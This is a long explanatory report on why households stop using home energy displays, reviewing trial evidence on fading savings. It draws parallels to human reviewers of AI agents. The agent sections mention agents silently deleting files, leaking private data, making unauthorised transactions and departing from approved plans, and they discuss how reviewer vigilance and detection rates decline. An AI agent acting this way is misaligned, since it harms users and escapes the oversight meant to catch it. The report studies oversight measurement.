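# Why people stop using home energy displays, and what that means for people who oversee AI agents

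## Energy displays, AI agent review and how decline is measured

An in-home display is a small screen, usually fed by a smart meter, that shows a household how much energy it is using and what that energy costs. Governments and energy companies have handed out these displays, and posted related letters, hoping that people who can see their energy use will cut it. Many households cut it a little at first, but then they look at the display less, and in many trials the savings shrink too.

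People who supervise AI agents may also pay less attention as the months go by. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps with little direction, and a person often approves its actions or checks its results. Energy researchers have been measuring this kind of decline for decades, while research on people who review agents is only a few years old. No study has compared the two directly, so any lesson drawn from one to the other is an inference that depends on what each field measures.

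### What a household sees

A traditional meter counts a running total, while a smart meter can record consumption for every half hour and send readings to the energy supplier automatically, according to the British government's guide *Smart meters*. The Energy Saving Trust, a British advice organisation, says smart meters send these readings at least once a month. Most British homes have separate gas and electricity meters, usually in a cupboard, and hardly anyone looks at them.

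Britain is a convenient example because suppliers there offer a home energy display with every smart meter, and the government's Smart Metering Implementation Programme specified the minimum that a display has to show. Electricity figures refresh every ten seconds and gas figures every thirty minutes. The screen shows the home's current power use and its cost, running totals for the day, week and month, and past totals going back eight days, five weeks and thirteen months. It also has an at-a-glance indicator of high, medium or low electricity use.

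Households can also set a budget, and the display alerts them when they go over it. Citizens Advice's *Using your smart meter's in-home display* recommends turning everything off except essentials such as the fridge, then switching appliances on one by one to see which cost the most. This exercise is useful the first time but much less informative the tenth, so when a study finds that people look at the display less, the reason may be that they have already learned from it.

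A home energy report is a letter or email that arrives every month or every few months. Todd, Perry and colleagues (2015) describe the version that Opower produced for customers of PG&E, a Californian utility. It compares the household's monthly use with the average of similar homes nearby and with the most efficient fifth of them, and rates the household "Great", "Good" or "Using More than Average". Households below the top rating also see how many dollars a year they would save by matching their efficient neighbours. The report then lists tips with the likely saving from each, and gives electricity customers a graph of their hourly use on an average day.

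A display has no effect unless someone goes to look at it, even though it updates its electricity figure 8,640 times a day. A report comes by post only a handful of times a year, but it arrives whether or not anyone was thinking about energy.

### How a trial produces a savings figure

Energy use varies a lot for reasons unrelated to feedback. The PG&E households that received no reports used an average of 476 kilowatt hours in April 2011 and 833 in August. The reports lowered use by roughly a third of a kilowatt hour a day, or ten a month. If a household were compared with its own past, changes in the weather would hide an effect that small.

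The standard solution is a randomised trial. PG&E's trial took about 145,000 households and assigned half of them at random to receive reports. The other half, the control group, received nothing and probably didn't know a trial was under way. Hot summers and price rises affect both halves alike, so any lasting difference in average use must come from the reports, give or take chance. The savings figure is then

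savings = (average use of control group − average use of treated group) ÷ average use of control group.

Some of the disagreement between studies is probably due to chance, which affects small trials more than large ones. Todd and colleagues estimated the effect separately for each day after each mailing. Even with some 70,000 households on each side, the standard error (the usual measure of how far chance could have moved an estimate) was around 0.06 kilowatt hours on most days. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of households, so a trial with 700 homes a side would have a standard error of about 0.6 on a single day, roughly twice the effect it was meant to detect. A careful small trial can reduce this error by using data from before the trial, which Todd and colleagues did not have in a form they could use for their daily estimates, but it still starts at a disadvantage.

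### The effect of offering and the effect of installing

Reports reach nearly everyone assigned to get them, because few customers opt out. Displays reach fewer people, because someone has to accept the device, plug it in and find a place for it, and many people don't.

Suppose a trial offers a display to 1,000 randomly chosen households and 500 install it. Together, the 1,000 use 3% less energy than the control group. This is the offer effect, which evaluators call "intention to treat". If the 500 who never installed the display did not change their behaviour, the installers must account for the whole difference. Provided the two halves used about the same amount of energy beforehand, the installers saved 3% ÷ 0.5 = 6%. This is the installer effect, which evaluators call "treatment on the treated".

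The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about non-installers. If the offer letter alone prompted them to save 1%, installers saved only 5%. Purchases in the control group would push the estimate the other way. If a tenth of that group bought a similar monitor themselves, and it worked equally well for them, the offer raised installation by 40 percentage points instead of 50, and the installer effect is 7.5%.

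The 3% figure is the right one for a government deciding whether to offer displays to the whole country, while the 6% figure is the right one for someone designing them. Comparing households that installed a display directly with those that turned one down is unreliable, because people who accept an energy monitor may well have been keener on saving energy in the first place.

Using data from an experiment with housing vouchers, Shroder, of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, and co-authors pointed out that earlier work had not addressed how far the "treatment on the treated" figure depends on the definition of treatment. For a display, treatment could mean accepting the box, plugging it in, or still having it switched on a year later. If only a quarter of the households still had theirs on, dividing the average saving across all 1,000 by that quarter would give 12%. This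 would be correct only if everyone who had unplugged the display saved nothing, including anyone who learned from it in the first week that the tumble dryer was expensive and has used a clothes line ever since. Savings figures for "active users" therefore deserve some suspicion.

### Looking less, saving less

Engagement is how often people look at the feedback or act on it, which researchers measure from device logs, app records or surveys. Savings are the reduction in metered energy use relative to the control group. Engagement can fall a long way without savings falling too.

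Citizens Advice suggests that people whose display makes them anxious check it only at set times, such as Wednesday and Saturday mornings, move it to a cupboard, or switch it off. The smart meter still sends readings to the supplier, so a researcher can measure the savings of a household that hasn't looked at its display for a year. If that household replaced an old freezer in the first month, the savings may be intact. Another household may check the screen every evening out of interest and use as much energy as before.

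Savings can also fade in two situations, and studies that report "fading" often mean only one of them. In the first, households keep the display or continue to receive letters, but the gap in energy use between treated and control households narrows anyway. Measuring this mainly requires following both groups for years. In the second, the feedback ends because researchers collect the displays or the utility stops the letters, and researchers measure how much of the saving remains. The cleanest design for this randomly assigns some treated households to continue receiving feedback and others to stop, and keeps the original control group for comparison.

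Mixing up these kinds of decline can lead to the wrong conclusion. If a study lends out displays for six months, takes them back, and finds no savings a year later, it has found fade after feedback stops. That result isn't evidence for or against habituation, which is a weaker response to a signal after repeated exposure. Habituation would appear as fade under continued feedback, but that fade could have other causes. People may have already made the changes they were willing to make, or the control group may have caught up by buying efficient appliances.

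The sample also changes over time. In the PG&E trial, 0.9% of households closed their accounts each month, mostly because they moved, and the rate was the same in both groups. At that rate, about a tenth of households leave in a year and around two in five leave over five years. Todd and colleagues assume that moving has nothing to do with receiving reports, which seems reasonable, but a five-year savings figure still describes only people who stay in the same home for five years.

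### Reviewing the work of an AI agent

AI agents are usually built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Instead of just answering a question, an agent carries out a series of steps, such as reading files, running commands or sending messages, without a person programming or directing each one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents may, for example, silently delete files, make private data public or carry out unauthorised financial transactions. Developers therefore give a person the power to stop, reject or correct the agent's work. This reviewer is often the person who set the task and wants it finished.

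Review commonly takes one of three forms. With permission prompts, the agent asks for approval before each action, such as running a command. One session can produce many prompts, each showing only a small part of what the agent is doing. Tools often include an auto-approve setting that lets the agent act without asking. Mitchell and colleagues call it "approval fatigue" when people keep approving prompts but stop paying close attention to them.

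In plan review, the reviewer makes one larger decision. The agent writes out the steps it intends to take, and the reviewer accepts or changes them before work begins. This gives the reviewer much more context, but the agent may later depart from the plan. Experienced developers still tend to treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, according to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite.

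The last form is review of finished work. In software this usually means reviewing a pull request, a proposed change to a code base that takes effect once someone accepts it. The reviewer can see the whole result and take time over it, but the result may be very long, and rejecting it does not undo what the agent did along the way, such as sending data somewhere it shouldn't have gone. Here too developers take shortcuts, for example by assuming that code is correct because it passes automated tests.

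The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* makes the strong claim that overseeing AI systems wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Part of the support comes from older research on automation, going back to Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over. The evidence specific to agents is newer and relies largely on developers' own accounts of their work. Together, this evidence is enough to take the claim seriously, but it doesn't show how quickly or how much reviewers get worse.

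The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. This includes being able to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the system's output, override that output, and halt the system. Under a 2026 amendment, the requirement applies to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

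### Approval rate and detection rate

The easiest number for agent software to record is the approval rate, the share of reviewed items that the reviewer lets through, but it doesn't measure whether the reviewer stops the harmful ones. Suppose ten of 1,000 permission prompts are harmful. One reviewer rejects exactly those ten, while another, clicking more or less at random, rejects ten harmless ones and approves all the harmful ones. Both have an approval rate of 99%, but the detection rate, the share of harmful items that the reviewer stops, is 100% for the first and zero for the second.

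For the same reason, a rising approval rate over several months is hard to interpret. The agent may have improved, the reviewer may have learned which requests are routine, or the reviewer may have stopped reading them. These explanations have very different implications for safety, but they look the same in the log.

Measuring detection directly is harder because somebody has to know which items were bad, and real bad items may be too rare to count. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a person who reviews 2,000 actions in a month sees about two harmful ones, which is too few to estimate a detection rate. Seeded test cases, which are known bad items placed in the reviewer's queue on purpose, get around these problems. However, they raise the share of bad items in the queue, and reviewers who know about the tests may read more carefully than usual.

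Detecting bad actions is to agent review what saving energy is to displays, and the time a reviewer spends on each item is the closest equivalent to engagement. A smart meter records a household's energy use whether or not anyone looks at the display, so energy researchers could discover from the readings that savings had faded. But nothing comparable records the bad actions a reviewer approves, so an organisation may not find out that its reviewers are catching fewer of them unless the damage surfaces later.

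Watching a home energy display and reviewing an AI agent's actions both require continued attention when little is happening. The display shows roughly what it showed yesterday, and the next permission prompt is very likely as harmless as the last fifty. But a household can learn most of what it needs from the display in a few weeks, act on it, and perhaps lose little by no longer looking. A reviewer who stops looking has no protection against the next bad action, which may be unlike any before it. It is therefore unclear whether the things that kept energy savings going after people stopped looking at their displays would also help reviewers, who need to keep looking.

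## Randomised trials of displays: how large the savings are and how long they last

In the spring of 2010, several hundred households of Google employees gained access to a live record of their electricity use, and within a month their estimated savings had halved. Many trials report only one average for the whole period, but Houde, Todd and colleagues (2013) estimated the savings week by week in *Real-time Feedback and Electricity Consumption*. They write that the savings "decrease and disappear" in the long term, though their data support the decrease much better than the disappearance.

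### Google's employees

The 1,743 employees who enrolled their homes in the trial were volunteers. Each household had to install a recording device itself or hire an electrician to do it. A web page called Google PowerMeter then showed a graph of electricity use in ten-minute intervals, alongside a forecast of the annual bill, a budget tracker and a comparison with the household's own past use. People saw PowerMeter only when they opened it, unlike a screen on the kitchen counter.

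Of the 1,628 households that qualified and agreed to take part, 1,089 installed the device. The researchers waited until the equipment had run for seven days before randomly choosing which households would see the data. A third of the households had dropped out by then, but nobody yet knew which group they would be in, so these dropouts could not make one group keener than the other. After the researchers removed 24 households with technical problems or hardly any data, 752 had feedback and 313 saw a blank page and received $10 in compensation. The 313 also gained access on 28 May, and recording continued until October.

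Houde and colleagues estimate that feedback cut electricity use by 5.7% over the whole period, or about 1.2 kilowatt hours a day, more than three times the saving from PG&E's letters. But the homes were unusual, because nearly four in five of the employees were engineers and more than half of the households earned over $150,000 a year.

### What the weekly figures assume

Most trials of this size meter both groups beforehand, which removes differences that random assignment leaves behind by chance. Houde and colleagues had no bills from before the trial. The simplest comparison, between the two groups from March to May, gave a saving of 8.9% with a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, which is too imprecise to be much use. They therefore relied on the summer, when both groups had feedback, to work out how much electricity each household normally uses. In simplified form their model is

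log(use) = household's normal level + effect of the date + effect of the weather + effect of feedback.

For small changes, a drop of 0.08 in the logarithm is about an 8% cut.

In summer every household had feedback, so the model can separate a household's normal level from the effect of feedback only if the researchers assume something about that effect. They first assume that it never changes, which gives the 5.7%. Then they let it differ in each of the first four weeks and assume that from the fifth week on it stays at one level, which they call a long-run steady state. Because the choice of week five is arbitrary, they repeat the estimate with later starting points. The table gives the estimated savings in per cent, with standard errors in brackets, for the earliest and latest starting points.

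| Weeks with feedback | Steady state from week 5 | Steady state from week 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 (2.1) | 7.6 (2.1) |
| 2 | 7.5 (2.1) | 7.0 (2.1) |
| 3 | 5.1 (2.2) | 4.6 (2.2) |
| 4 | 3.8 (2.3) | 3.2 (2.3) |
| 5 | 3.8 (2.4), all later weeks | 4.5 (2.4) |
| 6 | | 4.2 (2.4) |
| 7 | | 3.3 (2.5) |
| 8 and later | | 2.1 (2.6) |

The steady-state assumption can have a large effect on the long-run figure. Suppose two groups would use the same amount of energy without feedback, and feedback saves 4% for three months and nothing after that. In spring, only the first group gets feedback, and it uses 4% less than the second. In summer, the second group gets feedback too and saves 4%, while the first group no longer saves anything and so uses 4% more than the second. An analyst who assumes that feedback has the same effect on both groups in summer must conclude that the first group naturally uses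 4% more. The analyst then adds this 4% to the spring gap and estimates a saving of 8%.

So if savings kept shrinking after week five, the long-run estimate of 3.8% is too high. When Houde and colleagues start the steady state in week six, seven or eight instead of week five, the estimate falls to 3.2%, 2.6% or 2.1%. The raw readings are also consistent with shrinking savings. After 28 May, the newcomers used less electricity than the households that had been getting feedback since spring, and the two groups converged by the end of the eight months.

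### "Not significant" and "gone"

Researchers usually call an estimate statistically significant if a result at least that far from zero would occur less than 5% of the time when the true effect is zero. Some also mark results that pass a looser 10% threshold. In the five-week version of the model, the estimated saving is 3.82% in week four (standard error 2.31), which just passes the looser threshold, and 3.80% from week five onwards (standard error 2.36), which just fails it. The estimate hardly changed, but a reader who looks only at significance would conclude that the saving had ended.

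The 95% confidence interval for week five onwards runs from a saving of 8.4% to an increase of 0.8%, which includes both zero and the first week's saving of 8%. In the eight-week version, the interval runs from a saving of about 7% to an increase of 3%. With standard errors this large, a trial would fail to find a significant effect roughly three times out of four even if there were a real and lasting saving of 3%.

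Showing that savings fell requires testing the drop from 8.0% to 3.8% itself, and Houde and colleagues don't report that test. A real decline still seems likely, because the pattern appears in every version of the model and in the raw readings.

Houde and colleagues found average savings of 12.2% between 5 and 10 in the morning and 8.2% between 8 and 11 in the evening, but no savings distinguishable from zero around midday or overnight. In the first two weeks, use fell at all hours. From the third week, the daytime and night-time savings began to fade, while morning savings lasted. The paper is inconsistent about evening savings, which fade according to its introduction but persist according to its results section. The pattern looks more like changed habits, some of which lasted, than new appliances, because an efficient fridge saves electricity around the clock, while shorter showers and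 switched-off lights save it when people are home and awake.

### Displays offered door to door

Google's volunteers were keen enough to wire a device into their own homes. *Van inzicht naar besparing* (Van Soest and Curuk, 2026), a Tilburg University evaluation, covers people who had shown much less interest. The 4,709 Dutch households had an average disposable income a little over 60% of the national figure. Of these, 4,145 rented from a housing association in Vlaardingen, whose staff went door to door offering a free in-home display and installing it on the spot. The other 564 lived in Amsterdam and had asked a local advice organisation for help saving energy.

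Staff offered displays to 3,521 of these households and installed them in 1,819. In Vlaardingen, the association approached 7,722 homes in total. The most common reason for not getting a display there was being out when staff rang the bell (48%), followed by lack of interest (27%).

Neither city formally randomised households. In Amsterdam, volunteer energy coaches sometimes had a display with them and sometimes didn't, and they didn't know in advance whom they would visit, so chance largely decided who got an offer. In Vlaardingen, the association meant to offer a display to everyone, but the visits took from February 2022 to July 2023. Households that staff reached only in May to July 2023 therefore serve as the control group for energy use up to April 2023.

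The estimated effect is the change in the gap between groups. Suppose that in September, before any visit, households due for an October offer use 2 cubic metres more gas than households still waiting, and that in January they use 10 less. The estimated effect for January is then a reduction of 12 cubic metres. Van Soest and Curuk calculated this for each month's batch of offers, comparing each batch only with households that had not yet had an offer or never got one, and averaged the results. The Google trial, by contrast, relied on a summer in which every household already had feedback.

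In the first year, in practice June 2022 to April 2023, households with an offer used 2.7% less gas and 1.4% less electricity than those without. About half of them had a display installed, so van Soest and Curuk double these figures to get the effect on households that installed one, which is 5.4% for gas and 2.8% for electricity. Nearly all the gas savings came in the heating season.

The gas result looks more reliable than the electricity one. Even before the first visits, the households due for an offer used about 6.7 kilowatt hours more electricity a month than the control group. If that gap would have continued, the true electricity saving among households with an offer was 6.2%, not 1.4%. In Vlaardingen, the earlier group also lived in newer homes that were about ten square metres larger, and the head of the household was five years older on average. Van Soest and Curuk adjust for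 such differences, but adjustment is less reliable than random assignment.

They also report that households below the Dutch low-income line saved almost no gas on average, and infer from the wide confidence intervals that some of these households cut their use by about 20 cubic metres in December 2022 while others raised it by as much. That doesn't follow, because a confidence interval describes uncertainty about the group's average, not the spread of results among its households. Reactions may well have varied a great deal, but it is safer to conclude only that the average for this group is poorly known.

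### The second and third winters

The chapter on persistence uses only Amsterdam, because the housing association eventually visited everyone in Vlaardingen and left no control group there. It compares 166 households that received an offer between October and December 2022 with 398 that received none, using meter data up to December 2024. Electricity savings were still visible in the second winter and at the start of the third, though they seemed to be getting smaller. Gas savings followed roughly the same pattern, mainly in November and December.

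Van Soest and Curuk rightly call these estimates uncertain. Before the trial, the standard error of the difference in electricity use between the two Amsterdam groups was about 5% of average use. Comparing each household with its own past use makes the estimates more precise, but a sample this small still can't reliably distinguish a 3% saving from a 1% saving. The evaluation describes effects over two to three years, though the meter data end at most 26 months after an offer. The trial therefore gives some evidence that savings last beyond the first year, but little evidence of how quickly they shrink. In a survey two to three years after the offers, 58% of households that had installed a display said it was still working.

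### Dutch volunteers

An earlier trial, reported in *Energieverbruiksmanagers in Nederland* (Vringer, Boomsma and van Soest, 2021), used a similar display from the same manufacturer but recruited people who wanted one. Municipalities, housing associations and tenants' groups advertised a free one-year loan of the display, and almost 1,000 eligible households responded. The researchers gave displays to a random half, and someone visited each of these homes for about half an hour to install the display and explain it. Meter readings then continued for 7 to 18 months, depending on when the household joined.

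Households with a display used 6.9% less gas and 2.2% less electricity. *The impact of real-time energy consumption feedback on residential gas and electricity* (2025), the journal article by Boomsma and co-authors on this trial, reports a total saving of 5.8% of energy use. But according to the OECD's *Energy savings achieved with energy consumption managers*, most households that answered the survey did not believe the display had led to savings. Vringer and colleagues also found no sign that it had improved people's knowledge of how much energy different activities use. Boomsma and co-authors suggest that the display worked mainly by keeping the cost of energy in view.

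Households that had a display installed saved similar amounts in the two Dutch studies: 6.9% and 5.4% for gas, and 2.2% and 2.8% for electricity. The savings per household approached differed more, because about half of the households in Vlaardingen and Amsterdam never had a display installed. Using the volunteers' 6.9% as a forecast for a door-to-door programme would have overestimated its gas savings by a factor of two and a half.

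The volunteer trial is less informative about whether savings fade, because its published result is an average over the whole period. A 6.9% average could come from a steady saving or from one that started at 10% and shrank.

### Trials that found nothing

Vringer and colleagues also worked with an energy company to test a free phone app that showed energy use up to the previous day. They followed about 139,000 customers and emailed half of them at the end of June 2019 to encourage them to install the app. Over the next six months, they detected no difference in energy use between the two groups.

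This is a fair test of sending an email, but nobody knows how many people installed the app, so it is hard to tell how much the app itself saves. If the email led 2% of customers to install the app and they each cut their energy use by 4%, average use in the whole group would fall by 0.08%, which is very hard to detect even with 139,000 households.

A 2019 trial by Geelen and co-authors comes closer to a test of the technology. They gave households a reader that sent live smart meter data to an app, and found no difference from a control group. Only about half of the people they approached agreed to take part, while the control group did not have to agree. Willing people tend to be keener on saving, so this probably favoured the device, which makes the null result more convincing. But the sample was only about 600 households, so a saving of 2% could easily have gone unnoticed.

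### British pilots and early smart meters

The Energy Demand Research Project was a set of four large pilots run by British energy companies, and the regulator Ofgem published the results in 2011. Households with a real-time display used about 3% less electricity, though the savings ranged from 0 to 7% between groups, and the effect on gas was less clear. Vringer and colleagues don't count any of the four as a proper randomised trial. The companies assigned households to groups at random, but people in the display groups could then decide whether to take part, and take-up varied widely between groups. If the people who agreed would have cut their use by 2% anyway, because they were already thinking about energy, a display with no effect would appear to save 2%.

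Savings were of a similar size when Britain began installing smart meters in large numbers. *Smart Metering Early Learning Project* (Darby, Liddell and colleagues, 2015) reports that households with early smart meters used 2.3% less electricity and 1.5% less gas than households with traditional ones. Darby and colleagues thought a lasting saving of 3% was realistic if suppliers explained the displays better. The measured savings combine the effects of the smart meter, the display and the installer's visit, and households were not randomly assigned to get smart meters. Utility Week's *Smart meters have bigger consumption impact than anticipated* reported that a later government review of the suppliers' own analyses found bigger savings than officials had expected, but the review covered only the first year after installation.

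### Why small trials report large savings

Some published savings are many times larger than any of these. *Information provision and energy consumption* reports that in-home displays cut electricity use by around 20% compared with a sample of untreated households. In *Assessing the impact of energy coaching with smart technology interventions* (2025), 117 Amsterdam homes with coaching cut electricity use by 33% and gas use by 42%. Only 50 of those homes had a display, and the figures cover all 117, so they are weak evidence about displays in particular. Van Soest and Curuk's Amsterdam households had also received energy coaching, but they were compared with other coached households, which isolates the display's effect.

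Literature reviews show the same contrast between small and large studies. Vringer and colleagues cite a 2010 review by Ehrhardt-Martinez and co-authors that found savings of 6 to 10% in small display studies and 3 to 5% in larger ones. They also cite McKerracher and Torriti, who found in 2013 that newer studies, with more participants and better recruitment, showed smaller effects than older ones. Van Soest and Curuk put the usual range at 2 to 5%, drawing on McKerracher and Torriti and on a 2021 meta-analysis by Khanna and co-authors.

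Volunteering can affect the results in two ways. If people volunteer before researchers assign them at random, as in the Google trial and the earlier Dutch one, the result is correct for volunteers but may not apply to anyone else. It could even underestimate the savings other people would make, because keen volunteers may have already taken the easy steps. If people choose whether to take part after assignment, as in the British pilots, the result may be wrong even for those who took part.

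Chance and selective publication distort the estimates at least as much. Suppose displays truly save 2%, and many teams run small trials with a standard error of 2 percentage points. An estimate has to exceed about 3.9% to be statistically significant, and only about one trial in six will do so, by luck. If journals publish only those trials, the average published saving will be about 5%, two and a half times the true figure, even if no one has done anything wrong. Trials with a standard error of 0.4 points would almost always find a significant effect, and their average estimate would be about right.

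DellaVigna and Linos documented this effect in 2020 for nudges, small changes in how choices or information are presented, most of which had nothing to do with energy. The average effect was 1.4 percentage points in large field trials and 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. According to Vringer and colleagues, the published trials averaged just under 500 participants and could reliably detect only effects of more than 6 points, while the large trials averaged 10,000 participants and could detect effects of 0.8 points. Some of the difference was real, because the published trials also used more intensive methods, such as personal contact with participants. A half-hour home visit probably helps a household use its display, but it's harder to provide to seven million homes.

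Short trials also inflate the average saving, because savings fade over time. If we take the Google estimates with a steady state from week five at face value, a four-week trial would have measured an average saving of 6.1% and a year-long trial 4.0%, from the same households and the same web page.

### How general the fade is

Few of these studies can be used to measure whether savings fade while households keep getting feedback, because that requires a control group that goes without feedback for a long time. Researchers and housing associations understandably don't like to withhold a free device. Google's control group got access after three months, and Vlaardingen's had its devices by July 2023. After that, neither study had a control group for measuring the long-run effect.

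The evidence on how long savings last is mixed. Savings fell by about half within a month in the Google trial and seem to have declined slowly over two years in Amsterdam. According to Vringer and colleagues, a 2010 review by Ehrhardt-Martinez and co-authors, which was not limited to randomised trials, found signs that savings often last at least a few years, and sometimes grow, but only if the feedback continues. Vringer and colleagues also cite Dromacque and Grigoriou's analysis of 130 pilots, in which electricity savings were a third lower after 7 to 12 months, returned to their initial level in the second year and then rose above it. Dromacque and Grigoriou attribute the recovery to people forming new habits and replacing old appliances with efficient ones. That is plausible, but pilots that were going well may also have been more likely to continue beyond a year, which would explain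 part of the recovery.

Differences between the trials may help explain the different speeds. PowerMeter was a web page that people had to open, while the Dutch displays were mostly in living rooms and kitchens. The PowerMeter savings came from electricity and seem to have depended on daily habits, while the Dutch savings came mostly from heating, where one change to a thermostat lasts until somebody changes it back. The Dutch evaluation also covers an energy price crisis, when people had an unusually strong reason to keep saving energy. No trial has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't say which matters most.

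## Usage logs and interviews: how and why people stop looking

Meter readings can show that savings have shrunk, but not whether anyone still looks at the display. One of the most detailed early records of use comes from ten detached houses near Osaka. In February 2003, researchers gave each household a laptop that showed the running costs of the whole home and its main appliances in yen. For about nine months, the software logged every button the residents pressed.

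*Effectiveness of Displaying Energy Consumption Data in Residential Buildings* (Ueno, Tsuji and Nakano) reports that residents pressed buttons very often just after installation and that use then "decreased gradually", though people were still pressing buttons long afterwards. *Home energy monitors* (van Dam, Bakker and van Hal, 2010) describes a sharper decline in the same group's work, with use falling drastically in the first two to four weeks and then stabilising. Both descriptions allow for a steep early drop followed by some continued use. Over the whole period, households opened an average of about 760 graphs each, a little under three a day.

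If average use across ten homes levels off, every household might still be looking at the display now and then, or two enthusiasts might be looking every day while the other eight have stopped.

The Osaka study also can't show whether savings shrank as residents looked at the display less. Electricity use dropped 18% in the homes with a laptop and 5% in nine homes without one, but these figures compare the 28 weekdays before installation with 28 weekdays soon after it, when residents were looking most. The homes with a laptop also started out using about 50% more electricity than the others, so the two groups were not very alike.

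### Three years later

Van Soest and Curuk surveyed the Vlaardingen and Amsterdam households in the summer of 2025, and 255 of the responding households had had a display installed. Of these, 34% recalled looking at it more than seven times a week in the first weeks, and over half recalled looking at least five times a week.

Of the 58% whose display still worked at the time of the survey, 22% had looked at it more than seven times in the past week, 37% once or twice, and 17% not at all. Across all 255 households, the share looking more than seven times a week had fallen from 34% to about 13%, and just under half had looked even once. The survey ran from July to September, when the heating is off and there is less to see, so winter figures might be higher. But most homes with a display did not answer, and those that did were probably keener on it, so the figures may overstate use.

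Another 25% had unplugged the display. According to the evaluation's summary, they needed it less, which suggests that they had got what they wanted from it, but according to the survey chapter, they no longer used it, which is equally true of people who got bored. The remaining 17% disconnected the display because it no longer worked properly. An early version of the device had known problems, so that figure may be too high for later versions.

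### Keeping the display or taking €25

Van Dam and colleagues followed a Dutch pilot for 15 months. In June 2008, 304 volunteers received a small screen that showed their current electricity use, use over the past 24 hours and progress towards a daily savings target. After four months, each could keep the display or swap it for a €25 gift certificate. Eleven months later, 189 of them answered a questionnaire. Of these, 93 had kept the display and 96 had returned it.

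Participants read their own meters and made many mistakes. The researchers excluded households that had missing or inconsistent readings or where someone had moved in or out, leaving only 54. On average, these households used 7.8% less electricity than the year before during the four-month trial, and 1.9% less during the follow-up. Van Dam and colleagues point out that most studies would have stopped at four months and reported the larger figure.

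Savings varied widely between homes. One family saved 42.6% during the trial, while another used 33.6% more because it had just bought an air conditioner. The 95% confidence intervals are therefore wide, from about 4% to 11.5% for the trial and from about −1% to 5% for the follow-up. The pilot also had no control group, so a new plasma screen counts as a lost saving even if the household would have bought it anyway.

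The next table groups the 54 households by what they did with the display. Van Dam and colleagues adjusted the savings for how much electricity each household used beforehand.

| Household's choice | Households | Saving during the trial | Saving during the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the display and checked it daily | 14 | 16.7% | 7.8% |
| Kept the display without a daily habit | 12 | 6.3% | 1.7% |
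| Returned the display | 28 | 3.9% | −1.0% |

All 54 households had a display during the trial, and the future daily checkers were already saving four times as much as those who would return theirs. People who were getting a lot out of the display kept it and went on looking, so the last column doesn't show that a display works as long as people keep it and look at it every day. The researchers also identified the daily checkers from a questionnaire at the end of the 15 months, so they sorted households partly by outcome.

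Savings among everyone who kept the display fell from 11.9% to 5.0%, a loss of 6.9 percentage points, while savings among those who returned it fell by 4.9 points. Having the display for another eleven months did not visibly protect the savings.

Even this comparison is subject to selection bias. Suppose a family was away for much of the summer of 2008. Its electricity use would have been unusually low, so the display would have seemed very effective and the family would have been more likely to keep it. Its savings would then have shrunk the next year whether or not anyone looked at the screen. This regression to the mean would make the decline in savings among households that kept their displays look worse than it was.

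Van Dam and colleagues conclude that savings shrank at the same rate in all three groups. Their data don't support so strong a conclusion, because it rests on a test that found no significant difference between the groups, the smallest of which had only 12 homes. The daily checkers lost nearly twice as many percentage points as either other group, but they lost the smallest share of their initial savings, about half.

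Still, savings halved even among the people who checked the display every day, so looking less can't be the whole reason that savings shrink.

Of the 93 people who kept the display, 80 still had a working one in use, and 53 checked it every day at a fixed time, most often before going to bed. Van Dam, Bakker and Van Hal call this the "baseline check" in *Insights into the design, use and implementation of home energy management systems*, a later paper on this pilot and two others. The household checks whether the reading has dropped to what the fridge, ventilation and standby appliances normally use. If it hasn't, something has been left on. This check stays useful after people have finished learning from the display, which may be why the habit lasted.

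### Five explanations

Hargreaves, Nye and Burgess (2010), in *Making energy visible*, interviewed 15 British householders about why they had wanted a monitor, how they used it and what stopped them from changing more. In Australia, Snow, Buys and colleagues (2013), in *Curiosity to cupboard*, interviewed 23 householders and found that strong early interest gave way to disinterest, neglect and sometimes a broken device. The researchers deliberately concentrated on cases where the feedback had brought no lasting benefit, so their interviews help explain how people give up but can't be used to estimate how many do.

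Little research examines how seeing a number might lead people to use less energy, a gap that Buchanan, Russo and Anderson (2014) criticise in *Feeding back about eco feedback*. The five explanations below fit what households report, but none of these studies was designed to test them against each other.

The simplest reason people stop looking is that the novelty wears off. Residents in Osaka often clicked through the buttons in order from top to bottom, apparently exploring a new gadget. Van Dam and colleagues describe the Power-Aware Cord, a Swedish-designed power cable that makes the electricity flowing through it visible. Six households tried it for two months. They learned something about their appliances at first, but in the end all six compared it to Christmas lights.

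Another possibility is that the household has learned what it needed. In a three-month pilot of a Dutch display called the PowerPlayer, participants said they looked less once they understood their gas and electricity use, but would look again when buying an appliance. In the Japanese homes, residents turned down the cooling on five fridges and freezers, which then used 16% less electricity on average, and keeping that saving doesn't require checking the display every day.

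For households like these, looking less is reasonable. Ten seconds a day adds up to an hour a year, and once the fridge is set correctly that hour may achieve nothing. The display can still have been worth having. *Cultivating Energy Literacy*, a study of home energy systems, concludes that understanding one's energy use has value in itself. But the display benefits the environment only if the savings last, because making a device takes energy too. Van Dam (2013) calculated in her thesis, *Smart Energy Management for Households*, that it can take up to 24 months for the savings to make up for that energy.

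People may also be wrong about having learned enough. Two months into the Dutch pilot, a family of four that used slightly more electricity than average concluded that "further savings would barely be possible". They may have been right, but they had nothing to compare themselves with. In the Tilburg survey, households offered a display were 8.6 percentage points less likely to agree that they would save more energy if they knew how, yet they scored no better on questions about which activities use the most energy. The questions were about homes in general, so they could not show whether people had learned about their own homes, such as that the old freezer in the garage was expensive to run. Still, the results are a reason not to treat confidence as knowledge.

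A household may also stay interested but run out of savings it considers worth the trouble. In the Japanese homes, televisions' standby electricity use fell by 17.6%, while their use when switched on fell by only 1.0%. People were willing to unplug the television but not to watch it less. One household started unplugging its heated toilet, which was very effective, but within weeks was doing so much less often. Early savings figures include experiments that people later abandon, which could explain why savings shrink among those who still look at the display every day.

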